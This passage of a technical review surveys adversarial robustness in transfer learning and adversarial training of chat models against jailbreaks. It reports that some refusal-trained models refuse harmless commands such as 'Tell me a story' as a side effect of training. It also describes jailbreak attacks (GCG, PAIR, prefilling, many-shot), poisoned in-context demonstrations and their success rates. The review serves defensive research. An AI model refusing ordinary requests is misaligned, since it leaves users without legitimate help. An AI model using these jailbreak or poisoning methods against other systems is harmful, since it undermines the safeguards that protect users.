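Developers usually fine-tune all of a BERT-type model, as Liu and colleagues did with ALUM. This changes the encoder, so a sensitivity score measured before fine-tuning no longer describes it. Nern and colleagues compared linear heads with full fine-tuning, using no attacks during training in either case. Each table cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

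| Encoder and task | New head only | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 | 70.9% / 42.2% | 94.2% / 3.9% |
| CIFAR-100 to Fashion-MNIST | 84% / 56.2% | 95.1% / 40% |
| CIFAR-100 to Intel Image | 78.5% / 56.8% | 90.1% / 7.5% |
| ImageNet to CIFAR-10 | 92.4% / 15.8% | 98.6% / 38.4% |
| ImageNet to Fashion-MNIST | 87.2% / 0% | 95.7% / 63.5% |
| ImageNet to Intel Image | 91.2% / 85.3% | 93.9% / 85.8% |

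With the CIFAR-100 encoder, full fine-tuning improved clean accuracy but reduced robustness on every task, and removed nearly all of it on CIFAR-10. With the ImageNet encoder, it improved both. The biggest gain was on Fashion-MNIST, where fine-tuning reduced the sensitivity score from 53.2 to 9.0. Nern and colleagues suggest that a high score before adaptation may be a sign that the encoder needs fine-tuning. If an encoder isn't robust on the new kind of input, fine-tuning can't reduce its robustness much.

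The results may also differ because the attacks differed in strength. A fine-tuned model may withstand changes of 1/255 per pixel and still fail at 8/255, so these results do not show that robustness from ImageNet survives fine-tuning better than robustness from CIFAR-100.

### What ordinary pre-training passes on

Nern and colleagues noted that developers had not used adversarial training for models trained on very large datasets, such as BERT and GPT-3, and attributed this to its cost. It therefore matters what a downstream model gets from ordinary pre-training. In *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-robustness*, Zhang, Sang and colleagues (2021) compared networks trained from scratch on a task with networks of the same design that started from ordinary ImageNet pre-training.

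With full fine-tuning, pre-training raised accuracy on clean photographs of pets from 60.6% to 89.8% but lowered accuracy under attack from 40.2% to 15.7%. On CIFAR-10, it barely changed clean accuracy (95.4% and 95.5%) but lowered accuracy under attack from 57.3% to 1.3%. When Zhang and colleagues kept the encoder fixed and trained only the head, accuracy under attack was between 0% and 10.3% on all seven datasets. Fixing the encoder preserves however much or little robustness pre-training produced.

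This makes the networks trained from scratch look more robust than they were. Under a stronger attack with the same limit on the size of the change, their accuracy on the six photographic datasets was only 2.5% to 18.6%. The pre-trained networks did worse on five of the six, but better on photographs of flowers (11.4% against 3.5%). A fairer summary is that neither kind of network was robust and that pre-training usually lowered accuracy under the stronger attack.

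There is good evidence that the weakness came from the pre-trained model. Zhang and colleagues made a single faint pattern that fools the pre-trained network when added to almost any image. It also sharply reduced the accuracy of the fine-tuned networks but had little effect on those trained from scratch. They then built a dataset of noisy pictures of letters and made patterns that cause a network to classify an image as an "A". The pattern for the network trained from scratch contained visible edges of the letter, while the one for the fine-tuned network looked like noise and already worked in the earliest stage of fine-tuning, before the network had been trained on many letters.

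A text encoder could pick up unreliable cues from pre-training, such as words that often appear together in the text, and ordinary fine-tuning is not designed to remove them.

### Two networks with the same clean answers

*Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (Xing, Lin and colleagues, 2024) offers a theoretical explanation based on sparse coding. In this model, each observation is a mixture of many hidden features, only a few of which are active at once. The right answer depends on the features, but a two-layer network receives only the mixture, plus some noise. Each hidden node responds to one or more features and outputs zero if its signal is too weak.

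A simple example has three features, each 0 or 1, and the right answer is their sum. In the first network, each of three nodes receives one feature. In the second, each node receives the average of a different pair. In both networks, a node outputs 0 if the value it receives is below 0.3, and the network adds up the outputs of its nodes.

Both networks give the right answer on every clean input. If only the first feature is active, the first network's nodes output 1, 0 and 0. In the second network, the two nodes that read this feature output 0.5 each and the third outputs 0, so the total is 1 in both networks.

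Now an attacker adds 0.1 to every feature. In the first network, the two inactive features produce signals of 0.1, which are too weak to pass, so the total becomes 1.1. In the second, each inactive feature shares a node with the active one, which makes the combined signal strong enough to pass. These two nodes output 0.6 each, so the total becomes 1.2. The same attack therefore causes twice the error in the second network.

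Both networks have zero loss on clean data, but the first has a lower loss under attack, so only adversarial training favors it. Xing and colleagues call the result feature purification. In their model, the loss an attack can add grows roughly with $\epsilon\sqrt{mk}$, where $k$ is the typical number of active features and $m$ is the number of features a node reads. With nine features per node instead of one, an attack could add about three times as much loss.

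Some encoders that minimise the clean pre-training loss leave the downstream model vulnerable to adversarial attacks. But if adversarial pre-training produces an encoder in which each node responds to a single feature, ordinary training of a new head is enough to make the downstream model robust.

Xing and colleagues summarise the first part by saying that downstream training after clean pre-training is not robust, but their proof shows only that clean pre-training can produce a vulnerable encoder, not that it always does. The second part assumes perfect purification, whereas their result for labelled pre-training still allows a small share of nodes to respond to several features.

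The theory also covers contrastive learning, a form of pre-training without labels in which the encoder learns to tell whether two views, such as two differently altered copies of a picture, come from the same original. Xing and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10. They used the same images for pre-training and the downstream task, and trained only a new last layer in the second stage.

| Pre-training | Training of the new head | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
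|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 95.5% | 0.1% |
| Ordinary | Adversarial | 47.7% | 10.9% |
| Adversarial, with labels | Ordinary | 84.7% | 42.9% |
| Adversarial, without labels | Ordinary | 83.1% | 39.3% |

Adversarial pre-training gave nearly as much robustness without labels as with them. Adversarial training of the head did not make up for an ordinary encoder, and it halved the clean accuracy. For comparison, a network adversarially trained on the task throughout reached 49.5% robust accuracy.

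The label-free result comes closest of all these image results to the way language models learn. But contrastive learning, unlike next-word prediction, involves a decision about what should stay the same, since the developer chooses alterations that don't change what a picture shows.

### Learning a robust classifier from a prompt

In-context learning requires only worked examples in the prompt, called demonstrations, with no new head or fine-tuning. In October 2026, Kumano proved that robustness from pre-training on labelled tasks can transfer this way within one family of tasks.

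In each two-class task, a point with label $y=\pm1$ has the form

$$x=y\,U a,\qquad a\sim\mathcal N(\mu,\Sigma).$$

Every task has the same mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ but its own random rotation $U$. The model has to work out the rotation from clean demonstrations before it can classify the attacked point.

A two-coordinate example shows why ordinary pre-training fails. Suppose the first coordinate of $a$ has mean 1 and variance 1, and the second has mean 0.2 and variance 0.01. The second is more reliable on clean data because its mean is two standard deviations from zero, while the first's is one. But the second is much easier to attack, since a shift of 0.2 cancels its mean.

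The best classifier multiplies each coordinate by a weight

$$w_i=\frac{\mu_i}{\lambda_i+\tau},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the coordinate's variance and $\tau$ depends on the strength of the attack. Without an attack, $\tau$ is zero. If the attacker can move the point by 0.54, $\tau$ is 1.

| Classifier | Weights | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best without an attack | 1 and 20 | 98.7% | 0.5% |
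| Best under attack | 0.50 and 0.20 | 86.0% | 69.2% |

Ordinary pre-training leads the model to the first classifier, which is the fragile one, and more tasks and demonstrations only bring it closer. If both coordinates had the same variance, $\tau$ would shrink both weights by the same factor and the two classifiers would give the same answers. Kumano proves that ordinary pre-training falls short whenever the directions that carry the signal have at least two different variances.

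The number of those different variances, $r$, also limits how deep the model needs to be. Each layer lets the transformer multiply by the covariance once more, so a model with $L$ layers can build its weights from $\mu, \Sigma\mu, \dots, \Sigma^{L-1}\mu$. Kumano shows that $L\ge r$ layers are enough, so two are enough in the example. Fewer than $r$ may also work. In a simulation with $r=10$, a two-layer model came close to the best possible result.

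With enough layers and suitable weights, the model's error under attack exceeds the lowest possible error by an amount that shrinks as $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of clean demonstrations. For a model that has to learn its weights from $T$ pre-training tasks, the limit is of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt T}+\frac1N.$$

Ten times as many demonstrations make the second term ten times smaller. The first term shrinks only with more pre-training tasks, and making it ten times smaller takes 100 times as many tasks. The result also assumes that training finds the weights with the lowest loss. Kumano proves that gradient-based training does this, but only for a two-layer model in which one matrix is trained.

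### The price of robustness in the prompt

The example shows that the robust model loses some clean accuracy, and Kumano proves that unlimited data does not remove this loss. In simulations with 1,000 demonstrations, adversarial pre-training lowered clean accuracy from 98.4% to 94.0% compared with ordinary pre-training, but raised accuracy under attack from 45.1% to 77.6%.

A robust model also needs more demonstrations. Under Kumano's assumptions, when points have many coordinates, a single demonstration can bring a model within a fixed distance of the lowest clean error. The number needed to get equally close to the lowest error under attack grows with the square root of the number of coordinates, so 100 times as many coordinates require about ten times as many demonstrations. In the simulations, going from 10 to 1,000 demonstrations raised the adversarially trained model's robust accuracy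 from 67.8% to 77.6%. The ordinary model's robust accuracy fell from 63.5% to 45.1%, although its results varied widely between runs.

Kumano also tested six-layer transformers with standard attention on real photographs. The models received only 512 numbers summarising each photograph, and the attacker changed those numbers directly. Each task was to tell apart two kinds of object that had not appeared in pre-training. On Caltech-256, a collection of object photographs, adversarial pre-training raised robust accuracy from 23.8% to 62.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6%. On Tiny ImageNet, robust accuracy rose from 27.6% to 52.8%, but clean accuracy fell by about ten points.

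The October paper extends one that Kumano, Hiroshi Kera and Toshihiko Yamasaki published earlier in 2026. The earlier paper covered only single-layer transformers and two sizes of feature, and it bounded the average margin by which the model was right. A good average margin does not guarantee good accuracy. If nine answers are wrong by 0.1 and one is right by 10, the average margin is positive, but only a tenth of the answers are correct. The October paper's proof deals with the error rate itself.

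The setting Kumano analyses is still far from a real language model. The main theorems assume labelled pre-training tasks that all share one mean and covariance, and they use linear attention, which omits the softmax in standard attention. A language model picks up in-context learning from predicting raw text, and the proofs don't establish whether training against attacks on that prediction would make its in-context learning robust. Kumano writes that the approach's practical value at the scale of modern pre-training is unknown.

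### When the demonstrations are under attack

Kumano's attacker can move only the new point, not the demonstrations. In practice, an attacker may control the source of some examples in a prompt. Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of attack in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*. Their models learned to predict a number from 20 others, using 40 demonstrations for each pre-training task.

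An attacker who replaces one demonstration can provably make a single-layer transformer with linear attention output any number. The model's prediction is a weighted sum of the numerical answers in the prompt, so if one demonstration has a weight of 0.02, raising its answer by 50 raises the prediction by 1. The model cannot recognise the false answer as an outlier.

Anwar and colleagues found that transformers built like GPT-2 were vulnerable too. Adversarial training made them much more robust, whether during or after pre-training. Training against attacks on a few demonstrations also protected the models when an attacker changed more demonstrations. Like Kumano's models, these learned from tasks with known answers.

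Protecting a model against perturbed questions does not necessarily protect it against false demonstrations. Combining more demonstrations makes Kumano's model more accurate under attack, but the proof assumes that all the demonstrations are clean.

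## How adversarial fine-tuning loses pre-trained features

Developers who want a robust classifier usually start with an ordinary base model and attack it during fine-tuning, when the task and its labels are known. This may damage the general features that made the base model worth using. Dong and colleagues argued in 2021 that, for this reason, adversarial training "does not directly fit a conventional fine-tuning scenario". Their experiments support a weaker conclusion, since adversarial fine-tuning greatly improved robustness and guarding against the loss of old features improved it only slightly further.

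### Why attacked text could cause more forgetting

When a network trains on something new, it may lose abilities it had before. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and fine-tuning has this problem even without adversarial attacks. For example, the loss on a small set of film reviews does not penalize the encoder for losing features that those reviews don't need.

Dong and colleagues give two reasons why attacks should make forgetting worse. First, adversarial examples generally differ from pre-training text, since few people write "impossibly engineered circumstances". To classify these examples correctly, the model may have to move far from its pre-trained weights. Second, adversarial fine-tuning often takes several times as many steps as ordinary fine-tuning, which gives the weights more time to drift.

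They add that an adversarially fine-tuned model needs its pre-trained features more. Adversarial training tends to overfit, so the model may withstand attacks on its training reviews but not on new ones. General knowledge of language should help. For instance, a model that already treats "dull" and "tedious" as similar may need fewer examples to learn that swapping them doesn't change a review's verdict.

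### Weight distance as a proxy

As evidence, Dong and colleagues measured how far the classifier's weights moved from the base model's during fine-tuning on IMDB film reviews. The distance grew throughout adversarial fine-tuning. It was larger at the end when they put more emphasis on stable predictions under attack and less on clean accuracy.

This shows that the model changed more, but not that it lost anything useful. Suppose part of a network multiplies a positive input $x$ by $a$, replaces any negative result with zero, and multiplies what is left by $b$. With $a=0.1$ and $b=10$, the output is $x$. There are two ways to change these weights:

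| New weights | Distance from the old weights | New output |
|---|---|---|
| $a=10,\ b=0.1$ | 14.0 | $x$, as before |
| $a=-0.1,\ b=10$ | 0.2 | 0 |

The large change has no effect on the output, but the small one destroys the feature. The damage also depends on the input, because a change in how an encoder represents chemical terms will hardly matter for film reviews. Dong and colleagues raise both objections to weight distance, although it is their most direct evidence of forgetting.

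Later work on language models supports the objections. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned models of about 3 billion parameters on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and measured how much their scores fell on unrelated tests. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the base and fine-tuned models' outputs on the new task predicted this fall better than the size of the weight changes, which did not predict it consistently. A curve fitted to the divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language models, and 96% in a small network trained on images.

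The relationship between divergence and forgetting was weaker in *Retaining by Doing* (2025), with a correlation of 0.52. A straight line would explain only about 27% of the variation. Neither study used adversarial training, so their results are relevant to measuring forgetting in general but not to estimating how much forgetting is caused by attacks.

### Keeping the old features informative

Dong and colleagues propose a method called Robust Informative Fine-Tuning (RIFT), which tries to preserve information instead of weights. It keeps a frozen copy of the base model throughout fine-tuning. Let $T$ be the frozen encoder's vector for a review, $S$ the new encoder's vector, and $Y$ the label. The aim is to make $S$ as informative as possible about both of the others:

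$$I(S;Y,T)=I(S;Y)+I(S;T\mid Y)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The first term on the right rewards features that predict the label. The second rewards features that add information, beyond the label, about what the old encoder would have produced.

Maximising $I(S;T)$ without conditioning on the label would be simpler, but it would count the sentiment information that $T$ already contains twice. It could also hurt classification. The training loss for this term spreads the vectors of different reviews apart, while the classifier needs favourable reviews on one side and unfavourable ones on the other, so spreading all the reviews evenly could blur that division. If the loss spreads apart only reviews with the same label, the two groups can stay separate.

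In practice, the training program takes $N$ reviews with the same label and attacks each one. For each attacked review, it scores how well the new encoder's vector $\hat s_i$ matches each of the frozen encoder's vectors $t_1,\dots,t_N$ for the original reviews. The loss is low when the best match is the vector from the same review:

$$p_i=\frac{\exp f_y(\hat s_i,t_i)}{\sum_{k}\exp f_y(\hat s_i,t_k)},\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{info}}=-\ln N-\frac{\ln p_1+\dots+\ln p_N}{N}$$

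Here $p_i$ is the probability the program assigns to the correct match for review $i$. Small networks, separate for each label, compute the score $f_y$ and are trained along with the classifier. Every review in the comparison has the same label, so sentiment alone cannot identify the correct match. The new encoder therefore has to keep other information, such as whether the review is about a war film or a comedy.

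On average, $-\mathcal L_{\text{info}}$ is a lower bound on the mutual information between the two encoders' vectors, given the label. With 16 reviews, random guessing gives each match a probability of 1/16, and the bound is zero. If the right match always gets a probability of one half, the bound is $\ln 16-\ln 2\approx 2.08$. The bound cannot exceed $\ln 16\approx 2.77$, however much information the new encoder keeps, so larger groups allow a better estimate.

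RIFT runs the frozen encoder only on the original reviews because the encoder's vectors for attacked text may be unreliable. It multiplies this loss by a constant $\alpha$ and adds it to an adversarial fine-tuning loss, for which it finds attacks without using the label, as in virtual adversarial training.

Conditioning on the label improved robust accuracy in all eight comparisons, by 0.7 to 2.2 points. It mattered most on the sentence-pair dataset SNLI, where the version without conditioning did worse than plain adversarial fine-tuning in three of four cases. Keeping information from pre-training therefore doesn't always help. Dong and colleagues also found that too large an $\alpha$ reduced robustness.

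### Large gains and a small correction

Dong and colleagues tested the models with two attacks that replace words with near-synonyms. The Genetic attack keeps a population of 60 altered texts and improves it over 40 rounds. PWWS chooses which words to replace by how much they affect the prediction. Both attacks create new altered texts for each finished model, so the results below measure robustness better than results on the fixed hard examples used for ALUM and CreAT.

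The adversarial baseline trains on mixtures of the embeddings of a word and its substitutes, so perturbations can reach other words instead of staying within a small ball. Two further methods add a constraint on the weights. Weight decay towards the base model penalises distance from it, and Mixout resets each weight to its pre-trained value with a probability of 0.6 at every step. The table shows robust accuracy on 1,000 IMDB reviews.

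| Fine-tuning method | BERT, Genetic | BERT, PWWS | RoBERTa, Genetic | RoBERTa, PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 38.1% | 40.7% | 42.1% | 45.6% |
| Adversarial | 74.8% | 68.3% | 70.3% | 63.3% |
| Adversarial, with weight decay | 73.9% | 69.1% | 69.3% | 64.4% |
| Adversarial, with Mixout | 75.4% | 68.8% | 70.6% | 63.9% |
| RIFT | 77.2% | 70.1% | 73.5% | 66.3% |

Adversarial fine-tuning alone raised robust accuracy by 18 to 37 points, and RIFT added another 2 to 3, so adversarial fine-tuning accounts for 86% to 94% of the total improvement. Its share is even larger on SNLI, where it added 36 to 60 points and RIFT added another 1 to 2.

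These numbers are hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial training is unsuited to fine-tuning. RIFT may prevent only part of the forgetting, so the full harm could be more than 2 to 3 points. Even so, adversarial fine-tuning produced most of the robustness.

Clean accuracy is better evidence of a poor fit. On IMDB, RoBERTa's clean accuracy fell from 94.9% with ordinary fine-tuning to 80.1% with adversarial fine-tuning, and RIFT recovered only 4.1 of the 14.8 points lost. BERT started at 93.1%, and the paper gives two figures for it after adversarial fine-tuning, 74.6% and 78.1%. The higher figure is more plausible because the lower one is below the model's reported accuracy under the Genetic attack. An attack cannot make a model more accurate on the same reviews. With RIFT, BERT reached 78.3%.

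At that point, the Genetic attack lowered accuracy by only about one more percentage point. Almost all of BERT's remaining errors under this attack were errors it also made on clean reviews. If forgetting caused the fall in clean accuracy, RIFT did little to stop it. The training objective could also have caused the fall, because Dong and colleagues chose the strength of the stability penalty to maximise robust accuracy, not clean accuracy.

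Some evidence suggests that adversarial fine-tuning causes more forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning. When Dong and colleagues added the information term to ordinary fine-tuning of RoBERTa on IMDB, clean accuracy rose by only about 0.3 points, compared with 4.1 points in adversarial fine-tuning. This fits their explanation, but the term might also help by reducing overfitting. They did not test whether the fine-tuned models had lost particular abilities of the base model.

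In one small experiment, however, a model forgot less of its earlier tasks when some of its training examples were adversarial. Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, trained BERT to detect hate speech, then political bias, then gender bias. Afterwards, its accuracy had fallen from 78.1% to 69.9% on hate speech and from 69.5% to 62.4% on political bias. When adversarial examples made up 10% of the training data, the falls were smaller, from 75.8% to 69.8% and from 69.2% to 68.2%. This was a light form of adversarial training, and the experiment measured the loss of skills learned in fine-tuning, not in pre-training.

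### Changing fewer weights

A developer could also leave the base model's weights alone and train a few new ones. Han, Pang and Wu (2021), in *Robust Transfer Learning with Pretrained Language Models through Adapters*, inserted small trainable layers, called adapters, into each layer of a frozen BERT. They describe the result as the original features plus a learned correction:

$$h_{\text{adapted}}=h_{\text{original}}+f_{\text{adapter}}(x)$$

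The adapters first learned to predict hidden words in the task's own text, and then learned the task from labels. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, the PWWS attack succeeded less often against the model with adapters than against a fully fine-tuned BERT. Clean accuracy was 92.8%, compared with 92.3% for ordinary fine-tuning without the word-prediction stage. On several other tasks, adapters did clearly worse than full fine-tuning unless they had that stage.

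Han and colleagues studied the forgetting caused by ordinary fine-tuning, not adversarial training, and tested robustness on only one dataset with one attack. Adapters can also change the features substantially even when the pre-trained weights are frozen. A robustness bound calculated for the frozen encoder would no longer hold once adapters change its output.

Results for LoRA, which learns a compact correction to some of the model's weight matrices, are less encouraging. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) found that LoRA left attack success rates unchanged. Turbal and colleagues compared models fine-tuned only on 600 texts with models first trained on 12,000 texts for a related task. The extra stage made attacks more successful in 50% to 100% of the training sequences for fully fine-tuned models, and in 42% to 75% for models with LoRA. However, the LoRA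 models were larger, and larger models within each family tended to lose less robustness anyway.

*Small Data, Big Noise* (Cohen, Simai and Shaham, June 2026) combines adversarial training with adapters, LoRA and BitFit, which trains only the constants that a network adds at each layer. On small, noisy datasets, they report much larger gains with these methods than with full fine-tuning. We would expect this if limiting the change to the base model made adversarial training work better. The paper mainly addresses unfamiliar kinds of text and everyday noise, such as typing errors and swapped words. Protection against these may not extend to an attacker who searches for the most damaging change to the text.

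### Robustness rises and then falls

*On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed record of robustness during fine-tuning, but it covers image models and ordinary, non-adversarial training. The team used seven methods to fine-tune 231 models, all starting from a transformer pre-trained on 14 million labelled images. To measure robustness, they attacked the models repeatedly during fine-tuning, changing each pixel by at most 1/255 of the brightness range.

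On Caltech-256, robust accuracy rose to about 25% at step 400, then fell to about 10% by the end of training. Clean accuracy reached about 90% within 1,000 steps. The early rise is expected because a model with an untrained head classifies few images correctly, with or without an attack. The later fall is more informative because the model lost robustness while still improving on clean images. This trade-off was much milder on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes all appear in the pre-training data.

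Li and colleagues compared methods by plotting clean against robust accuracy at many points in training and keeping the best combinations. The table gives the area under the resulting curve, where larger is better. CUB-200 contains photographs of 200 bird species.

| What the method trains | CIFAR-10 | Caltech-256 | CUB-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head only | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Added constants (BitFit) | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
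| Rescaling factors (IA3) | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| LoRA | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Adapters | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| Compressed adapters (Compacter) | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| All weights | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.09 |

Changing fewer weights did not reliably help. Training only the head leaves the encoder unchanged, but it was the worst method on CIFAR-10 and among the worst on Caltech-256 and CUB-200. Adapters did slightly better than full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 and worse on the other two datasets. The best method depended on the task, and an ordinary encoder may have had little robustness to preserve.

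Li and colleagues explain the fall in robustness differently from Dong and colleagues. They suggest that the model learns new cues from the downstream data that are useful on clean images but easy to attack. Preserving old features would help against forgetting, but a model could keep them all and still be fragile because it relies on the new cues. Adversarial fine-tuning targets those cues directly, which may be why it accounts for most of the gain on IMDB. The experiments on images don't show which explanation is right, and Li and colleagues left adversarially trained models to future work.

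### Larger pre-training sets

In *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) found cases where a model pre-trained on more data kept less of its general ability after fine-tuning than one pre-trained on less. They fine-tuned each model on one of eight variants of ImageNet, such as sketches or cartoons, and tested it on the other seven. This measures accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of image, not accuracy under attack.

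A model pre-trained on LAION-2B, a collection of two billion images, lost an average of 38.1 points after full fine-tuning, while a model of the same design pre-trained only on the much smaller ImageNet gained 1.3 points. Hwang and colleagues also compared smaller CLIP models and found that the loss grew with the amount of pre-training data, from 7.3 points for 100 million images to 23.8 for 400 million and 33.0 for two billion.

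The fine-tuning method mattered at least as much. With a different optimiser and a low learning rate, the loss fell from 38.1 points to 4.8. Training only the head reduced it to 2.0, and LoRA reduced it to 3.6. But when CLIP's text encoder supplied the classifier, LoRA lost 52.5 points and full fine-tuning lost 37.4, so LoRA did not reliably prevent these losses here either.

*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports that language models become more sensitive to changes in their weights as they train on more tokens, and that longer pre-training can make the fine-tuned model worse. Its theoretical analysis suggests that the harm is greatest when the pre-training and fine-tuning tasks are poorly matched, and that regularisation may not prevent it. Adversarial text matches the pre-training data less closely than ordinary text does, so adversarial fine-tuning could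 cause more forgetting in today's heavily pre-trained models than it did in BERT. No published experiment appears to have tested this.

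## Adversarial training of chat models after pre-training

Adversarial fine-tuning could harden the film-review classifiers because every review came with a correct label. A chat model handles many tasks, such as giving recipes, code and advice, and most requests have many good answers. Developers can still pick one behaviour, usually the refusal of harmful requests, and define what counts as a failure. The adversarial example is then a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a harmful answer out of a model that normally refuses.

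Pre-training does not teach a model to refuse harmful requests. A base model only continues the text, and dangerous instructions are a plausible continuation of a request for them. Developers teach refusal afterwards, so adversarial training also happens at that stage. It needs a set of harmful requests, each paired with an answer the developers want and one they don't.

### Human-written attacks in 2023

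Neel Jain and colleagues tried adversarial training after pre-training in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), but searching for new attacks during training would have taken too much computation. Finding one jailbreak could take hours even on several GPUs, and they estimated that it took five to six orders of magnitude more computation than an attack on an image. They instead used harmful prompts that people had written for an earlier project, so the experiment only approximates adversarial training.

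A harmless request should get an answer with or without a jailbreak attached, so it is unclear what an attack on it would be. But a model trained only on harmful prompts and refusals soon refuses everything, so they mixed harmful and harmless prompts, drawing a harmful one a fifth of the time. They fine-tuned LLaMA, a base model with 7 billion parameters.

The resulting model complied with 94% of plain harmful requests and 96% of those with a jailbreak. Without the harmful prompts in training, the figures were 95% and 96%. Starting from a model that already followed instructions helped slightly (89% and 95%). These models refused few harmful requests even without a jailbreak, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether adversarial training can protect a model that does refuse them. When Jain and colleagues also trained the model away from the harmful answers, it replied to most requests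 by repeating "cannot" or "harm".

### Continuous adversarial training

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, credit R2D2 with the first real success. R2D2 trains on text attacks found by search and saves time by reusing each attack for several steps. One weight update still took 26 minutes on an A100 GPU. The method from Xhonneux and colleagues took 3.2 seconds, but on batches a quarter of the size.

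Their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), perturbs the embeddings of the harmful request $x$ and leaves its words alone. The attacker looks for the small perturbation that makes a particular harmful answer $y^-$ as likely as possible:

$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon}\ \log p_\theta(y^-\mid x+\delta)$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the change to the embedding of token $i$. The limit $\epsilon$ was between 5% and 10% of the average size of an embedding, and the search took ten gradient steps. The trainer then minimises

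$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(y^+\mid x+\delta^*)+\log p_\theta(y^-\mid x+\delta^*)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(v\mid u)\big].$$

The first term moves the model towards a safe answer $y^+$, which in these experiments was always "Sorry, I can't do that." The second moves it away from the harmful answer. The last term uses ordinary requests $u$ with good answers $v$, so the model does not learn to refuse everything.

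The second term can cause problems because it has no lower limit. Cutting the harmful answer's probability from 1% to 0.01% lowers the loss by 4.6, as much as raising the safe answer's probability from 1% to 100%. Training could therefore keep lowering the loss indefinitely while the model's output became incoherent, which may be what happened to Jain and colleagues' model. Xhonneux and colleagues set a cut-off for each of the first two terms, beyond which further improvement barely lowers the loss.

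Their other method, CAPO, builds the stopping point into the loss. It compares the model with a frozen copy of the original, $p_0$:

$$h=\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+\mid x+\delta^*)}{p_0(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(y^-\mid x+\delta^*)}{p_0(y^-\mid x)},\qquad \text{loss}=\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

With $\beta=0.25$, the target for $h$ is 2, so the odds of the safe answer over the harmful one should be $e^2\approx7.4$ times what the original model gave without an attack. Going past this target raises the loss again. This also keeps the model close to the original, so CAPO needs no ordinary data.

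Xhonneux and colleagues tested the models on 40 harmful requests from HarmBench, using attacks on real text. Training on embeddings protected the models against these attacks in most cases. After CAPO, Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters) withstood every attempt by the three main attacks. After CAT, Mistral-7B and Phi-3-mini were still often vulnerable to PAIR, an attack that rewords the request rather than adding a string of tokens as GCG does. The researchers also ran CAPO on the smaller Gemma model without any perturbations, as a control. This model gained no robustness, so the extra training on refusals was not enough without the perturbations.

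However, the models had partly learned to refuse commands rather than harmful requests. Most HarmBench requests are commands. The model trained with R2D2 refused both "Tell me a story" and a request for bomb-making instructions in the same form, but answered both when they began with "Could you please". Xhonneux and colleagues saw the same tendency in their models. In the training data, a request's grammar was a good predictor of whether it was harmful, and attacking the embeddings of those requests did not change that.

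Standard tests can miss this fault because they often leave out the chat template, the fixed formatting that surrounds a user's message in normal use. A model may refuse most requests in a chat and still score well on multiple-choice questions given as plain text.

### Perturbing the inner layers

Latent adversarial training perturbs the vectors inside the network instead of the embeddings. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) is motivated by evidence that fine-tuning often suppresses a harmful ability without removing it. Inner layers represent text more abstractly than embeddings do, so an attack there might reactivate the suppressed ability without having to find a prompt that does so.

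If $f$ is the part of the network before the attacked layer and $g$ the part after it, the model normally computes $g(f(x))$. The attacker changes this to $g(f(x)+\delta)$ and picks $\delta$ to make the harmful answer likely. The trainer then updates the model to give the safe answer despite the change. Sheshadri and colleagues attacked four layers at once, spread evenly through the network, and changed only the prompt positions. Their main version also attacked the embeddings.

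The table shows how often attacks succeeded against Llama-3-8B. Refusal training uses the same kinds of safe and harmful answer but no perturbations.

| Attack | Original chat model | Refusal training | With embedding and latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

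Refusal training without perturbations produced 80% to 93% of the total improvement on four of the five attacks, whereas in the Gemma control, training without perturbations achieved nothing. The adversarial part was necessary only against PAIR, because refusal training alone made the model more vulnerable to that attack. The attacks' true success rates are probably lower than those in the table, because Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that in some cases most of the "successes" their automatic grader counted were false alarms.

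The model seemed to lose little usefulness. Its accuracy on MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice questions, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, and it still complied with 99.8% of harmless requests. On the older Llama-2, the method matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure and used about 36 times fewer GPU hours.

### Adding reworded requests

A jailbreak may reword a request completely, which takes it far outside any small ball around the original embeddings. Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025), in *MixAT*, therefore place the ball around a rewording. If $\mathcal R(x)$ is a set of rewordings of $x$, the allowed inputs are

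$$\{\,x'+\delta:\ x'\in\mathcal R(x),\ \|\delta\|\le\epsilon\,\}.$$

In half of the training batches, the program replaces the harmful request with a rewording and then perturbs its embeddings. In the other half, it perturbs the embeddings of the original request, as in CAT.

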